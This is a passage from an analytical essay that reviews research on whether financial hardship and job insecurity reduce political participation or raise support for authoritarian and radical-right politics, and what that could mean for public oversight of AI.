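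The most recent study, *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026), takes a different approach by examining long-term hardship. Huang and Zhu surveyed 468 people in two historically poor counties in rural China. Those who felt shorter of money rated themselves lower on planning, attention and self-control. A bandwidth tax would produce this pattern, but disorganized people may also earn less or spend more, and a single survey cannot show which came first. The survey measured attention by agreement with one statement, "I am easily distracted". The scarcity scale also overlaps with the planning measure, because it includes the statement "I do not take future expenses into account", which comes close to describing poor planning. Huang and Zhu present their findings as correlations, and the study adds little to the case that money worries cause poor concentration.

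The evidence for the bandwidth tax is stronger than the evidence for tunneling, but it mostly concerns severe hardship. The farmers' results make it fairly likely that months of debt and uncertainty impair thinking. The payday study makes it unlikely that an ordinary shortage before payday does so to any important degree. As for tunneling, people who are short of money do seem to focus more on prices, but there is little evidence that they neglect other things as a result.

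### From puzzles to public affairs

The main experiments measured reaction times, financial choices, performance on pattern puzzles and scores in a game. None measured what people knew about politics, how much news they followed or whether they had an opinion about AI. Applying the results to public oversight therefore takes several further assumptions, even if the bandwidth tax is real.

One assumption is that financial stress narrows attention for long enough to affect oversight. Most of the tests took minutes, while people usually have weeks to pay attention to a political issue. Suppose money troubles stop someone from thinking about anything else for the last three days of each month. If a regulator accepts comments for 60 days, she still has 54 on which to write one. But if the only opportunity were a public hearing on one of her bad days, she could miss it. A farmer in debt for months,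 or a programmer who spends a year looking for work, could miss the whole comment period.

Following politics can also take less effort than an IQ test. A voter who knows that her union opposes a bill may not need to read it. Dang and colleagues' point about relevance also applies here, since someone who does badly on a pattern puzzle may still follow news about AI closely if her job is at stake.

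The theory of tunneling doesn't predict whether people under financial stress would notice or neglect AI policy. People who focus narrowly on their income might notice rules about automation but overlook rules on surveillance or the safety of advanced models. In that case, insecurity would change what the public scrutinizes without necessarily reducing the total amount of scrutiny. But a worker might also think only about the bills due on Friday and ignore a law that could save her job in two years.

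The bandwidth tax should do the most harm to oversight that requires ordinary people to concentrate for a long time, such as reading a technical proposal, gathering evidence for a complaint or appealing an automated decision. It should interfere less with marking a ballot.

Mani and colleagues recommended in 2013 that governments spare poor people long forms and complicated rules, which use up attention much as taxes use up money. They later described an Indian program to add iron to flour. Families were supposed to tell the miller only once whether they wanted it, but millers made them ask every time they brought grain, and participation collapsed. This suggests that a complaints system for AI would lose people if they had to fill in a new form for every unfair decision, and that designers could prevent some of that loss without first making anyone more financially secure. The example does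 not show that poverty caused the collapse, because richer families might also have stopped asking.

Research on voter turnout has also drawn on scarcity theory. Turnout is a real political act, but people can miss an election for reasons unrelated to attention.

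## Do people in financial difficulty take less part in politics?

Poor people tend to vote less than richer people. Political scientists often explain this with the resource model, the theory that people take part in politics when they have the time, money and skills to do so. Donating takes money, attending a planning hearing takes a free evening, and writing to a regulator takes some practice. In this theory, poverty also reduces people's interest in politics and their political efficacy, which is their belief that they can understand and influence politics.

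A related theory, the elite-power model, holds that poor people stay out of politics because they see that money buys influence and conclude that voting is pointless. The mobilization model instead predicts that hardship will drive people into politics.

The gap in turnout between rich and poor can be large. Schaub (2021), in *Acute Financial Hardship and Voter Turnout*, cites research that found turnout in Germany hardly differed between social classes until the 1980s, but the gap had reached 20 percentage points by 2013. This doesn't prove that a lack of money keeps people from voting. Someone who left school at 16 may earn little and also find politics confusing, and a pay raise would not help them understand it. Politicians also have less reason to help people who don't vote, so not voting could be a cause of poverty as well as a result. If hardship leaves some people too exhausted to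 take part in politics and makes others angry enough to start, a survey may find no average effect even though both groups have changed.

Better evidence comes from events that changed people's finances for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a factory closure, a quirk of the calendar or a cutoff date in a mortgage program.

### An Austrian village without work

Nearly all the workers in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, depended on one textile factory. The factory closed around 1929, and three years later only 80 villagers had jobs. A team of psychologists from Vienna studied the village in 1931 and 1932. They did not want to seem like outside observers, so they handed out clothes, taught sewing, offered free medical care and joined the local political groups.

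People in Marienthal used to read a lot and argue about politics. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel present records showing how much of this activity disappeared.

| Activity | Change |
|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library, 1929–1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper, 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics | −27% |
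| Social Democratic Party membership, 1927–1931 | −33% |
| Athletic club membership, 1927–1931 | −52% |
| Glee club membership, 1927–1931 | −62% |
| Cremation society membership, 1927–1931 | +19% |

Cost explains little of the decline. The library had stopped charging for loans, the clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing, and the Social Democrats' main paper cost unemployed readers less than half as much as the lighter one. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, reports that people didn't read the newspaper even when they got it free. They also had more spare time than ever. A simple resource model, in which only time and money matter, therefore fits Marienthal badly. The psychological part of the theory fits better, since people seem to have lost interest. The groups that kept their members tended to offer a practical benefit, such as covering funeral costs.

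Voting hardly changed. Turnout was 92% in 1929, 94% in 1930 and 92% in 1932, and the Social Democrats' share of the vote stayed at about 80%. But voting was compulsory in Austria, so these figures don't show that people still cared about politics. Election results can hold steady, as they did here, while newspapers, meetings and party membership decline.

One kind of political activity increased, as villagers wrote to the authorities more often to accuse neighbors of working while drawing unemployment relief. Such reports rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, but the number that proved justified rose only from six to seven. This is discouraging for oversight that relies on fire alarms, because it suggests that hardship could produce more complaints without giving the authorities much more useful information.

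Jahoda and colleagues studied one village and had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. Some of their figures start two years before the closure, and some of the decline came from people moving away. The glee club shrank most, because many of its members were office staff who left when the factory shut. The factory had also been the center of social life, and the villagers lost it at the same time as their wages. Marienthal therefore can't show whether people withdrew because they were poor or because they no longer had a workplace to go to.

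### When pay has to last longer

Schaub found a way to study a lack of money without a loss of work. Most German employees are paid once a month, on the last day banks are open. When a month ends on a weekend, the money arrives on the Friday before. In 2026, for example, May ended on a Sunday, so May's pay arrived on Friday the 29th and had to last 32 days, until Tuesday, June 30. The previous payment had to last only 29 days. The same pay had to last about 10% longer, and rent was due at the end of that period.

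Such long gaps come at irregular intervals, so they are hard to plan for. People's interest in politics doesn't affect when the gaps occur, which makes this a good natural experiment. Schaub also checked that the long gaps caused hardship. In one survey, the share of people reporting financial difficulties rose toward the end of these months but stayed flat in other months. Separate data showed that poor people had more unpaid bills.

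Schaub then examined surveys that asked more than three million Germans whether they would vote if there were an election the following Sunday. Among poor people (those with less than 60% of the median income), the share who said yes was 1 to 5 percentage points lower in months with a long gap, depending on the survey, and 1.5 to 11 points lower at the end of those months. He sums this up as a drop of about 4 points. There was little effect on the population as a whole.

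More than nine-tenths of the respondents came from one series of daily telephone polls, where the effects were smallest. Schaub suggests that telephone polls give less reliable data, especially on poor people. That may be right, but estimates from small surveys also vary more by chance, so the true effect at the end of the month could be closer to 1.5 points than to 4.

Schaub also compared turnout in 1,089 German elections held between 1946 and 2019. Turnout was 2 percentage points lower in months with a long gap. Among the 238 elections held in the last week of a month, the difference was 5 points.

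### Do the two figures agree?

The 4-point drop in the surveys is for poor people, while the 5-point drop in the elections is for all voters, most of whom are not poor. The two figures therefore do not measure the same effect. Schaub found that the hardship affected only people in the poorest third of the population. If so, the whole drop in turnout would have to come from that third.

| Share of voters affected | Drop in total turnout if theirs falls 4 points | Drop in theirs needed to cut total turnout by 5 points |
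|---|---|---|
| 16% (people below the poverty line) | 0.6 points | 31 points |
| 33% (the poorest third) | 1.3 points | 15 points |

The two results therefore differ by a factor of four to eight. For example, Schaub estimates that a 5-point drop in turnout among poor Germans would mean more than half a million fewer votes. The same drop among all 65 million eligible voters would mean 3.25 million fewer.

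Several things could explain part of the gap. Some people may tell a pollster that they would vote and then stay home, so the surveys could miss part of the effect. A person who stays home may also influence whether friends and relatives who aren't poor vote. The effect was strongest in local and regional elections, which people may find easier to skip than the national election that many survey respondents probably had in mind.

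These explanations are unlikely to account for the whole 31-point drop, which would mean that two or three extra days without pay kept almost a third of poor people from voting. The 238 elections also provide much less data than their number suggests, because many took place on the same day and only some came at the end of a long gap. When Schaub left out municipal elections, only 51 remained, though he still found a drop of 4 points. The election results support the claim that hardship lowers turnout, but the surveys are a better guide to how much.

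### Stress, isolation and alienation

Schaub's surveys also give some evidence about why people lose the will to vote. When the month was long, respondents more often reported lacking energy or feeling sad and restless. They were also more likely to think that politics was too complicated for them and that they could not influence it. Their interest in politics did not consistently fall, though. This fits poorly with the theory of tunneling, which would predict that people short of money pay less attention to everything else.

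The evidence on isolation is mixed. Hardship lowered turnout intentions among poor people who lived alone but not among those who lived with a partner, which is consistent with company helping. But the surveys did not consistently show that people saw other people less in long months.

In Schaub's interviews with 21 poor people in Berlin, isolation came up often. A retired bookkeeper said she often had only 30 euros for the last ten days of the month and avoided meeting people because it always cost money. Another person followed current affairs closely but stayed away from political events because they had no transit ticket. Someone who sometimes spoke at public forums about being poor often passed up the chance, worried that people would suggest lunch afterward.

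Many interviewees also felt alienated from politics. One called it "a puppet show", and others thought that politicians served only the rich. These opinions fit the elite-power model, but people may have held them for years, regardless of how much money they had that week. Schaub did not have the data to test whether stress or alienation caused the drop in turnout.

The effect was clear among the working poor but not among unemployed people living on benefits. Schaub thinks this is partly because the German state pays unemployed people's rent, often the largest monthly bill, and partly because they have more practice at living on very little. If he is right about the rent, even modest security can protect participation, and the people most exposed to this kind of hardship may be those who still have jobs but whose pay has fallen behind.

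### Cheaper mortgages and the 2012 election

If financial trouble keeps people from voting, relieving it should lead some of them to vote again. Liu, McCartney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Household Finance Shapes Political Participation*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, using records of 10.8 million registered US voters who had mortgages. Interest rates fell sharply after the financial crisis, and homeowners who refinanced at lower rates typically saved more than $300 a month.

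Borrowers who refinanced between 2009 and 2012 were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to vote in the 2012 presidential election than similar borrowers who did not, even after the researchers accounted for whether each person had voted in 2008. The effect grew with the savings, from 1.75 percentage points for people whose interest rate fell by less than one percentage point to 2.5 for those whose rate fell by two or more.

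People who manage to refinance may be better organized, and therefore more likely to vote anyway. So Liu and colleagues also used a cutoff date in a federal program that helped people refinance when they owed a lot compared with the value of their home. A loan qualified only if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, had acquired it by May 31, 2009. Lenders decided when to sell the loans, so borrowers on either side of the date should have been similar, and the two groups had voted at the same rate in 2008.

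Borrowers whose loans qualified for the program were 13 percentage points more likely to refinance and 0.6 points more likely to vote. If the program affected turnout only by helping people refinance, the extra votes all came from the additional 13% who refinanced. Dividing 0.6 by 0.13 gives an increase in their turnout of between 4 and 5 percentage points, and the paper's more exact figure is 4.4. Two other methods, which used differences in when people had borrowed and how much, both gave about 3.8 points.

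These results make it fairly likely that financial relief raises turnout, at least among homeowners. But the relief may also have helped people stay in their neighborhoods or made them more grateful to the government, and Liu and colleagues do not try to separate these effects. The sample leaves out renters and anyone who lost or sold their home before the election, and 88% of the people in it voted. The effect was largest among people who belonged to neither major party, who tend to vote less regularly.

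McCartney (2017), in *Does Household Finance Affect the Political Process?*, found that when local house prices fell by 10%, turnout among homeowners with mortgages dropped by 1.6 percentage points. Renters in the same places voted as much as before, which suggests that the homeowners voted less because of their own finances rather than the state of the local economy.

### When hardship brings people out to vote

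Research on unemployment is more divided. *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) used official voting records to follow individual Swedes through nine elections between 1970 and 2018. People became somewhat less likely to vote when they were unemployed, including those who had lost fairly well-paid jobs. The effect came mainly from the young. It was weaker among people who had worked where most of their colleagues voted, so the habits people pick up at work may outlast the job.

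The effect can also persist after people find work again. The Oxford researcher Leo Azzollini found that people who had previously been unemployed were less likely to vote, especially if they had felt stigmatized, according to *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says study* (2021). This matters for AI because the clearest sign of its effect on jobs so far is weak hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, who may vote less for years afterward if they start adult life without steady work.

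Yet high unemployment sometimes goes with high turnout. Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, argued that a bad economy brings Americans out to vote, contrary to the older view that it keeps them at home. Charles and Stephens, in *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout*, also found that turnout in elections for governor fell when local wages and employment rose, though turnout for president did not change. They attribute this to free time rather than anger. People who work more have less time to learn about politics, and this matters most in elections that get little publicity. The resource model counts time as well as money, so job loss could lower participation by taking away money and also raise it by giving people time.

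These findings are easier to reconcile if personal hardship and local hardship have different effects. Suppose a county has 100,000 workers, and unemployment rises from 4% to 8%. If turnout falls by 5 points among the 4,000 people who lost their jobs, the county loses 200 votes. But if the news worries the 92,000 people still at work, and their turnout rises by half a point, the county gains 460 votes. A study of individuals would then correctly find that losing a job lowers turnout, even though total turnout rises in counties where unemployment goes up.

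The local economy also seems to influence how people respond to their own job loss. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) describes a comparison of Americans who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with others who lost theirs in the four weeks after it. The first group was less likely to vote than the second where state unemployment was low, but more likely where it was high. Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2020) found in *Beyond opportunity costs* that unemployment lowered turnout even when many others were out of work, though by less than when few were.

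People who lose a job in good times may blame themselves, while those who lose one in a recession may blame the government. Politicians also have more reason to appeal to unemployed voters when there are many of them. If this is right, AI layoffs when unemployment is 4% are more likely to make people withdraw from politics than the same layoffs in a recession.

The length of the hardship probably matters too. A few days without money can make someone tired and discouraged, but a party or union needs more time than that to organize the people affected. A year-long recession gives it that time, though longer hardship doesn't reliably lead to more action. Marienthal had a strong workers' party, years of unemployment and a single cause for everyone's troubles, but its people still withdrew, and by then few of them believed that anything would change.

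Layoff announcements are the closest match to the current fear of AI. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) studied about 85,000 notices that US employers filed before closing plants or laying off large numbers of workers. It compared counties that had large announcements with similar counties in the same state that had none, in elections from 1996 to 2024. Turnout afterward was 0.14 percentage points lower in the counties with large announcements, a difference that could be due to chance. With a different way of comparing elections, it was 0.19 points lower, which was probably not due to chance.

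That small change in the total combines a fall of 0.32 points in Republican votes, as a share of citizens of voting age, with a rise of 0.18 points in Democratic votes. Survey data suggest that few people switched parties and that Republican-leaning voters instead became less likely to vote than Democratic-leaning ones. The response was also larger than later job losses could explain, so the announcements themselves may have had an effect. Fear of layoffs may therefore lead some people to take part in politics and others to stop, with little change in the number who vote.

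### What a small drop in turnout changes

Even if hardship clearly lowers turnout among the people it affects, its effect on an election can be small. If 10% of eligible voters fall into hardship and their turnout drops by 4 percentage points, total turnout falls by 0.4 points, or 4,000 votes in a state with a million eligible voters.

The missing votes can change the result only if they would have favored one candidate. Suppose 60% of the 4,000 people would have voted for one candidate and 40% for her opponent. She loses 2,400 votes and he loses 1,600, so her margin shrinks by 800. If about 700,000 people vote, that is roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which would change the result only in an extremely close race.

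A small effect can matter more if hardship is concentrated in one place. If a large employer automates its offices and 40% of a town's voters fall into hardship, the same 4-point drop among them lowers the town's turnout by 1.6 points. That could decide a close local vote on a data center. The effect can also grow over time, because voting is partly a habit and people who miss one election are more likely to miss the next.

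Even this may overstate the effect on AI policy. Few Americans chose a candidate in 2026 because of AI, so the loss of a few thousand votes would hardly change what politicians think the public wants from AI companies. The existing turnout gap between rich and poor is a bigger problem. In Germany, the gap between classes is 20 points, several times the likely effect of a late paycheck or an expensive mortgage.

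### Participation beyond voting

Researchers often study turnout because governments keep good records of it, but voting is one of the least demanding ways to take part in politics. Complaining to a regulator, attending a hearing or helping a campaign group takes more time and confidence, and may cost money. Under the resource model, hardship should therefore reduce these activities more than it reduces voting.

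Some evidence suggests that they do. In Schaub's surveys, poor Germans were less likely to belong to a party, sign petitions or contact a politician. Demonstrating was the only activity they were more likely to take part in, and it takes little money and no experience of writing to officials. But these are correlations, with the same problems as the link between income and voting. Schaub's comparison of long and short months did not cover these activities.

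In the village of Marienthal, the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members while voter turnout stayed above 90%, which suggests that hardship could reduce political participation much more than election results would reveal. If AI has a similar effect, the first signs would be fewer people at union meetings and public hearings, but nobody collects national figures on how many people in financial trouble stop attending them.

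Organizations can remove some of the obstacles without making people richer. Some of Schaub's interviewees volunteered for a network of anti-poverty groups, which usually paid their expenses. They said having a scheduled meeting got them out of the house. Membership alone helps less reliably. In the surveys, hardship had a weaker effect on members of political parties, but its effect on union members was no weaker than on other poor people.

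Only one of the 21 people Schaub interviewed had clearly become more politically active because of her situation. She was a 58-year-old baker who had not voted for years. She voted again in 2017 because the Alternative for Germany, a new right-wing populist party, seemed to share her anger.

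## Does insecurity raise support for authoritarian leaders?

The baker's vote for the Alternative for Germany doesn't show whether she wanted a leader who ignores the courts, or whether she would give up elections to get one. Research on economic insecurity covers four different outcomes, and writers often cite evidence about one as if it were evidence about another.

Authoritarian values, votes for radical-right parties, approval of leaders who ignore rules, and rejection of democracy are different things. Authoritarian values are a preference for order and conformity, enforced if necessary, over individual freedom. Researchers measure them with questions about obedience, tradition and punishment. People vote for radical-right parties for many reasons. Approval of leaders who ignore rules is an opinion about how to govern. Rejection of democracy goes further, since someone can approve of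 a president who defies the courts and still expect to be able to vote him out.

Someone who thinks children should obey may still strongly support parliament, and a radical-right voter may want more referendums. Public oversight of AI depends on courts, legislatures and journalists who can contradict a leader, so attitudes to rule-breaking and democracy matter more to it than views on children's obedience.

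### Chinese imports and authoritarian values

The best evidence on values comes from studies of trade. Chinese exports grew enormously from the 1990s onward, and some places lost factories to the competition while others were barely affected. *The economic origins of authoritarian values* (Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues, 2021) used a 2017 survey to compare people in different parts of Britain. It measured exposure as Chinese imports per worker in each travel-to-work area, an official zone that approximates a local labor market (summarized in *Local economic shocks from globalisation are linked to an increase…*, 2021). Chinese competition hit north-west England harder than the south-east, and manufacturing jobs and average wages fell in the worst-affected areas.

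People in the more exposed areas held significantly more authoritarian values. The difference came mainly from authoritarian aggression, roughly a readiness to use force against people who break social norms. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues think economic decline frustrates people's plans, and this frustration turns into aggression.

They argue that the imports helped cause authoritarian values because imports grew mainly through China's own reforms and its entry into the World Trade Organization, not through events in British towns. The result also held when they accounted for demographic differences and immigration. But a single survey can't show whether individual people changed their minds. If liberal people are quicker to leave a declining town, the town can become more authoritarian without anyone's values changing.

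An earlier study by Ballard-Rosa, Jensen and Scheve (2018), *Economic Decline, Social Identity, and Authoritarian Values in the United States*, explains the method in more detail. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local jobs by the growth in Chinese imports relative to the US market for its products, then added up the results. If imports of Chinese furniture grew by an amount equal to 20% of the US furniture market, a district where 15% of workers made furniture would score 3 points for that industry, and a district where 1% did would score 0.2.

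Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, so the measure could partly reflect prosperity. The researchers therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict its exports to the United States. Export growth to all these countries at once probably came from changes in China.

Their survey of 1,800 Americans in September 2017 used 18 statements to measure authoritarian values. Among white respondents in counties that were more than 30% non-white, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised authoritarian values by about a third of a standard deviation. Elsewhere the effect was about half as large. In the diverse counties, a two-standard-deviation increase also made people 25 percentage points more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. This effect is very large, but the estimate is based on a few hundred people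 and compares places with very different exposure.

Ballard-Rosa and colleagues explain the role of diversity with a model in which members of an ethnic majority get some of their self-esteem from their wages. When wages fall, they try to restore it by making minorities conform. The extra punishment they want for nonconformity is

*ρ* × wage loss × minority share / *δ*,

where *ρ* is how much wages matter to their self-esteem and *δ* is how much they care about conformity. The same wage loss therefore leads to four times as much extra demand for punishment where minorities are 40% of the population as where they are 10%.

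Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”*, examined all of the four outcomes except votes: authoritarian values, approval of unconstrained leaders and support for democracy. They compared survey answers from 15 West European countries with the growth of Chinese imports in each respondent's region. People in regions where these imports grew more were less supportive of democracy and more favorable to a strong leader free from parliament and elections. But they were no stricter about raising children, no more opposed to abortion and no more supportive of harsh punishment for criminals.

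The effects were small. Where imports had grown by an extra €340 per worker, a typical difference between regions, support for a strong leader was 0.02 to 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale, depending on the method.

These results partly conflict with the British and American ones, in which authoritarian values did change. Differences in the survey questions may explain some of the conflict, because statements about crushing troublemakers are more political than questions about children's manners. Economic decline can apparently make people more tolerant of unconstrained leaders without making them stricter in private life, so surveys of personal values could miss the change that matters most for oversight.

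### The dispute over economics and culture

Other researchers reject economic explanations. The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in 2018 that Trump's voters were reacting to a threat to their group's status, not to economic hardship. In this view, white Americans who felt their group was losing status would have voted for him even if their factories had stayed open.

Colantone and Stanig object to how such studies separate the two causes. Suppose a factory closure makes people hostile to immigrants, and that hostility leads them to vote for the radical right. A researcher who compares only people who are equally hostile will find that the closure made no difference, even though it changed votes by making people more hostile.

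The economist Dani Rodrik thinks part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. In *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (2020), he points out that culture may explain why a populist party has many supporters but is less able to explain why it suddenly gains more, since culture usually changes slowly. In his analysis of a survey of 4,270 Americans, for example, worry about money did not distinguish Trump's voters in general from other people, but it did distinguish the 154 who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and switched to Trump in 2016. The switchers were also more hostile to racial equality than other Obama voters.

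Culture can sometimes cause a backlash without economic decline. Rodrik describes research by Marco Tabellini on US cities between 1910 and 1930. Immigration raised employment there, even in the jobs where immigrants competed most with US-born workers, but it still helped conservative politicians. The hostility was mainly toward Catholics and Jews, who should have had the same economic effect as Protestant immigrants.

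*The populist backlash against globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024), a statistical review of causal studies, is the most systematic attempt to weigh the economic evidence. It found that economic insecurity typically explained about a third of recent surges in populism. If a party rose from 10% to 16% of the vote, insecurity would account for about two of the six added points. The review also found that journals were more likely to publish studies with positive results, but the link between insecurity and populism remained after correcting for this.

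Economic insecurity and status are hard to separate, because a job provides both income and standing. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) treats the risk of unemployment as a threat to the roles and routines that give people value and identity. If so, a well-paid accountant who fears replacement by AI might move to the political right before she loses any income.

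Economic decline also doesn't always push people in the same direction. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological realignment in the parts of the United States most exposed to Chinese imports. According to Rodrik's summary, competition from China helped Republicans in mostly white districts, while in mostly non-white districts it helped liberal Democrats at the expense of moderate ones.

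### Robots and the radical right

Studies of technology are more relevant to AI, but they have mostly measured votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not measure exposure by people's current jobs alone, because robots might already have affected which jobs people held. For example, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe from factory automation.

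They therefore estimated which job each person would probably have had in the pre-robot labor market. They combined this with how easily a machine could do that job and how quickly the country was adopting robots. Two people in the same town could have very different exposure on this measure, a difference that comparisons between regions would miss.

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, reports a difference of 3.5 percentage points between people a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the range of exposure. That is large, since average support for the radical right in the sample was about 5%. The effect remained when Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status. If robots also strengthen those attitudes, as Colantone and Stanig's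 work on trade suggests, the full effect could be larger.

*We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that exposure to robots also lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and their belief that they could influence politics. People who are dissatisfied with democracy may want a better one, so the finding does not show that robots made people want a dictator.

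Stanig suspected that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction favored the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. That would fit the mobilization model, since a displaced worker without a union has one fewer organization offering her a left-wing explanation of what happened. The team was still collecting data to test this.

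### Educated workers who feel vulnerable

AI threatens office workers more than industrial robots did. In a 27-country survey used in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025), about a third of respondents thought a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was likely to replace them within five years. The share was about the same for people with and without degrees.

Among people with higher education, those who felt vulnerable were about three percentage points more likely to support a populist or radical-right party. Their support for left, green and mainstream conservative or liberal parties did not differ significantly. Feeling vulnerable made no significant difference among people without higher education as a whole. But among the least educated people with good incomes, those who felt vulnerable were much more likely to support the radical right, which suggests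 that having something to lose may matter more than being poor.

Workers who felt vulnerable also wanted more generous unemployment benefits and similar help. People who want such help are less likely to support the populist right, so this partly offset vulnerable workers' shift toward it. Knotz thinks authoritarian feelings may explain the rest of that shift, but the survey had no questions that could measure them. His results are therefore evidence about party support, though he presents them as part of a wider authoritarian trend in rich democracies.

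It is also unclear whether feeling vulnerable leads people to support populist parties or whether those parties' gloomy messages make their supporters feel vulnerable. The survey ended just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it records how people felt about automation before most of them had used a chatbot.

Even if technology causes the whole three-point difference, the effect on the total vote would be small. If half of voters have degrees and a third of those feel vulnerable, the populist right would gain about half a percentage point of the total vote. If AI doubled the share who feel vulnerable, the populist right would gain another half point. That could decide a very close presidential race but would change only a few seats in a parliament elected by proportional representation.

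### Why the cause of a layoff might matter

*The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether automation makes people want authoritarian leaders. Between December 2021 and January 2022, about 3,500 Americans read that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. The reason given varied at random: the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt.

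Participants then rated how much they agreed that politicians should prevent such layoffs, and how good different kinds of leader would be at preventing them. Three descriptions were meant to capture authoritarian traits: a politician who does not feel constrained by the rules, one who understands that force is sometimes necessary, and one who helps local people even if it upsets others in the country. Two more, a political outsider and a politician who listens to the people, were meant to capture populism.

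| Difference from bankruptcy, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Production moves abroad | Technology replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians should prevent the layoffs | +1.42 | +0.85 |
| Rating of authoritarian traits | +0.23 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Rating of populist traits | +0.07 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |

Participants wanted politicians to act against automation, though less strongly than against offshoring. But only offshoring raised their ratings of authoritarian traits, and by less than a quarter of a point. Those ratings were already slightly above the middle of the scale among people who had read about a bankruptcy.

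This result limits how far the robot study applies without contradicting it. Baccini and colleagues compared layoffs caused by automation with layoffs caused by bankruptcy, rather than with no layoffs. If every kind of mass layoff makes people somewhat more favorable to authoritarian leaders, the experiment would not detect it. The experiment also measured reactions to a few lines of text, while Anelli and colleagues studied votes by people whose working lives may have changed over years. Someone can also believe that a leader who breaks rules would be good at saving jobs without wanting such a leader in office.

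A worker who loses out to a robot may also blame something else. If his hours shrink and a politician blames immigrants, he may vote for that politician without ever deciding that technology calls for a strong leader. In that case, automation could increase support for the radical right even though mentioning automation to people does not.

Baccini and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cause might matter. Stopping a private company from moving abroad is difficult, so people may conclude that only a leader willing to break rules could do it. But the same seems true of stopping a company from buying software, so this reason does not explain the difference well. Another possibility is that people who feel they have lost control look for someone who promises to restore it, especially against an outside threat.

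An earlier version of the paper, *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, gave most weight to group identity. Offshoring benefits foreign workers, whom a politician can name and attack, but when a robot replaces someone, no other worker gains the job. Economic downturns also differ in their political effects. Research that Rodrik reviews found that financial crises since 1870 raised the far right's vote share by about four percentage points, while ordinary recessions had no similar effect.

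AI does not fit neatly into either category. For Americans, many of the most obvious people to blame are the executives and investors of American companies, so a campaign against them is more likely to be about wealth than nationality, as Sherrod Brown's was in Ohio. For a translator in Germany or a call-center worker in India, the company that sells the AI may well be American, so losing work to it could feel more like losing work to a foreigner.

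Politicians can also influence whom voters blame. An American candidate could say that China will take the jobs unless the United States builds AI faster, which would turn anger about layoffs into an argument for deregulation. Employers sometimes automate part of a job and send the rest abroad, so voters could blame either automation or offshoring. Nobody knows yet which explanation they will find convincing. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the experiment plan to study reactions to job losses from new AI technologies.

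### Restricting AI and keeping it accountable

A leader who rejects constraints might still be harsh with AI companies. Baccini and colleagues note that Trump threatened Carrier, Toyota and Harley-Davidson with unspecified consequences if they moved US production abroad, and that a French minister threatened to nationalize a steel plant. A president who wanted to look tough on automation could threaten an AI company in the same way.

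Such a threat might restrict AI by limiting what a company builds or how customers use it. AI is accountable when people outside the company or agency that runs it can find out what it does, challenge its decisions and get a remedy. A country can restrict AI heavily without making it accountable, or make it accountable with few restrictions.

| | Outsiders can examine and challenge AI | Outsiders cannot |
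|---|---|---|
| **Many restrictions** | A legislature bans some uses, inspectors publish their findings and courts hear appeals | A president orders companies to withdraw products and explains nothing |
| **Few restrictions** | Companies may sell most products but must disclose how they work and answer lawsuits | Companies sell what they like, and the government silences critics |

Suppose a president forces a company to stop selling software that replaces truck dispatchers. The dispatchers keep their jobs, at least for a while, but a job applicant rejected by another of the company's programs still can't find out why. The company also learns that it needs to please the president. It might open an office in a swing state or give the security services access to its models, and the public might never hear about the bargain.

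Several left-wing politicians have proposed a tax on robots, which would also restrict automation. A legislature would have to debate the tax, companies could challenge it in court, and journalists could find out who paid and who was exempt. None of these checks is guaranteed when a restriction depends on one person's threats.

A leader who escapes legal limits could damage both kinds of oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Inspectors can't inspect honestly if the president can fire them for an unwelcome finding. A nurse is less likely to report a dangerous system if she expects retaliation, and her complaint achieves little if judges are afraid to rule on it. If the leader attacks AI companies, that doesn't repair this damage or limit the AI that the government's own police or tax officials use.

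Legislatures often fail to pass AI laws at all, and a forceful leader might benefit the public by making companies disclose information that years of hearings had not produced. But the disclosures would depend on the leader's continued interest, and he could withhold whatever embarrassed his own government.

Authoritarian-leaning leaders would not necessarily attack AI companies. Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties in Europe mostly describe AI as an opportunity. Trump threatened manufacturers over offshoring, but he defended the data center industry in 2026 and rejected new restrictions on advanced AI. One president is not much evidence, but his record fits the experiment, in which Americans wanted a rule-breaking leader more when jobs moved abroad than when machines replaced workers.

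## Does the prospect of AI job loss make people more or less willing to engage with AI policy?

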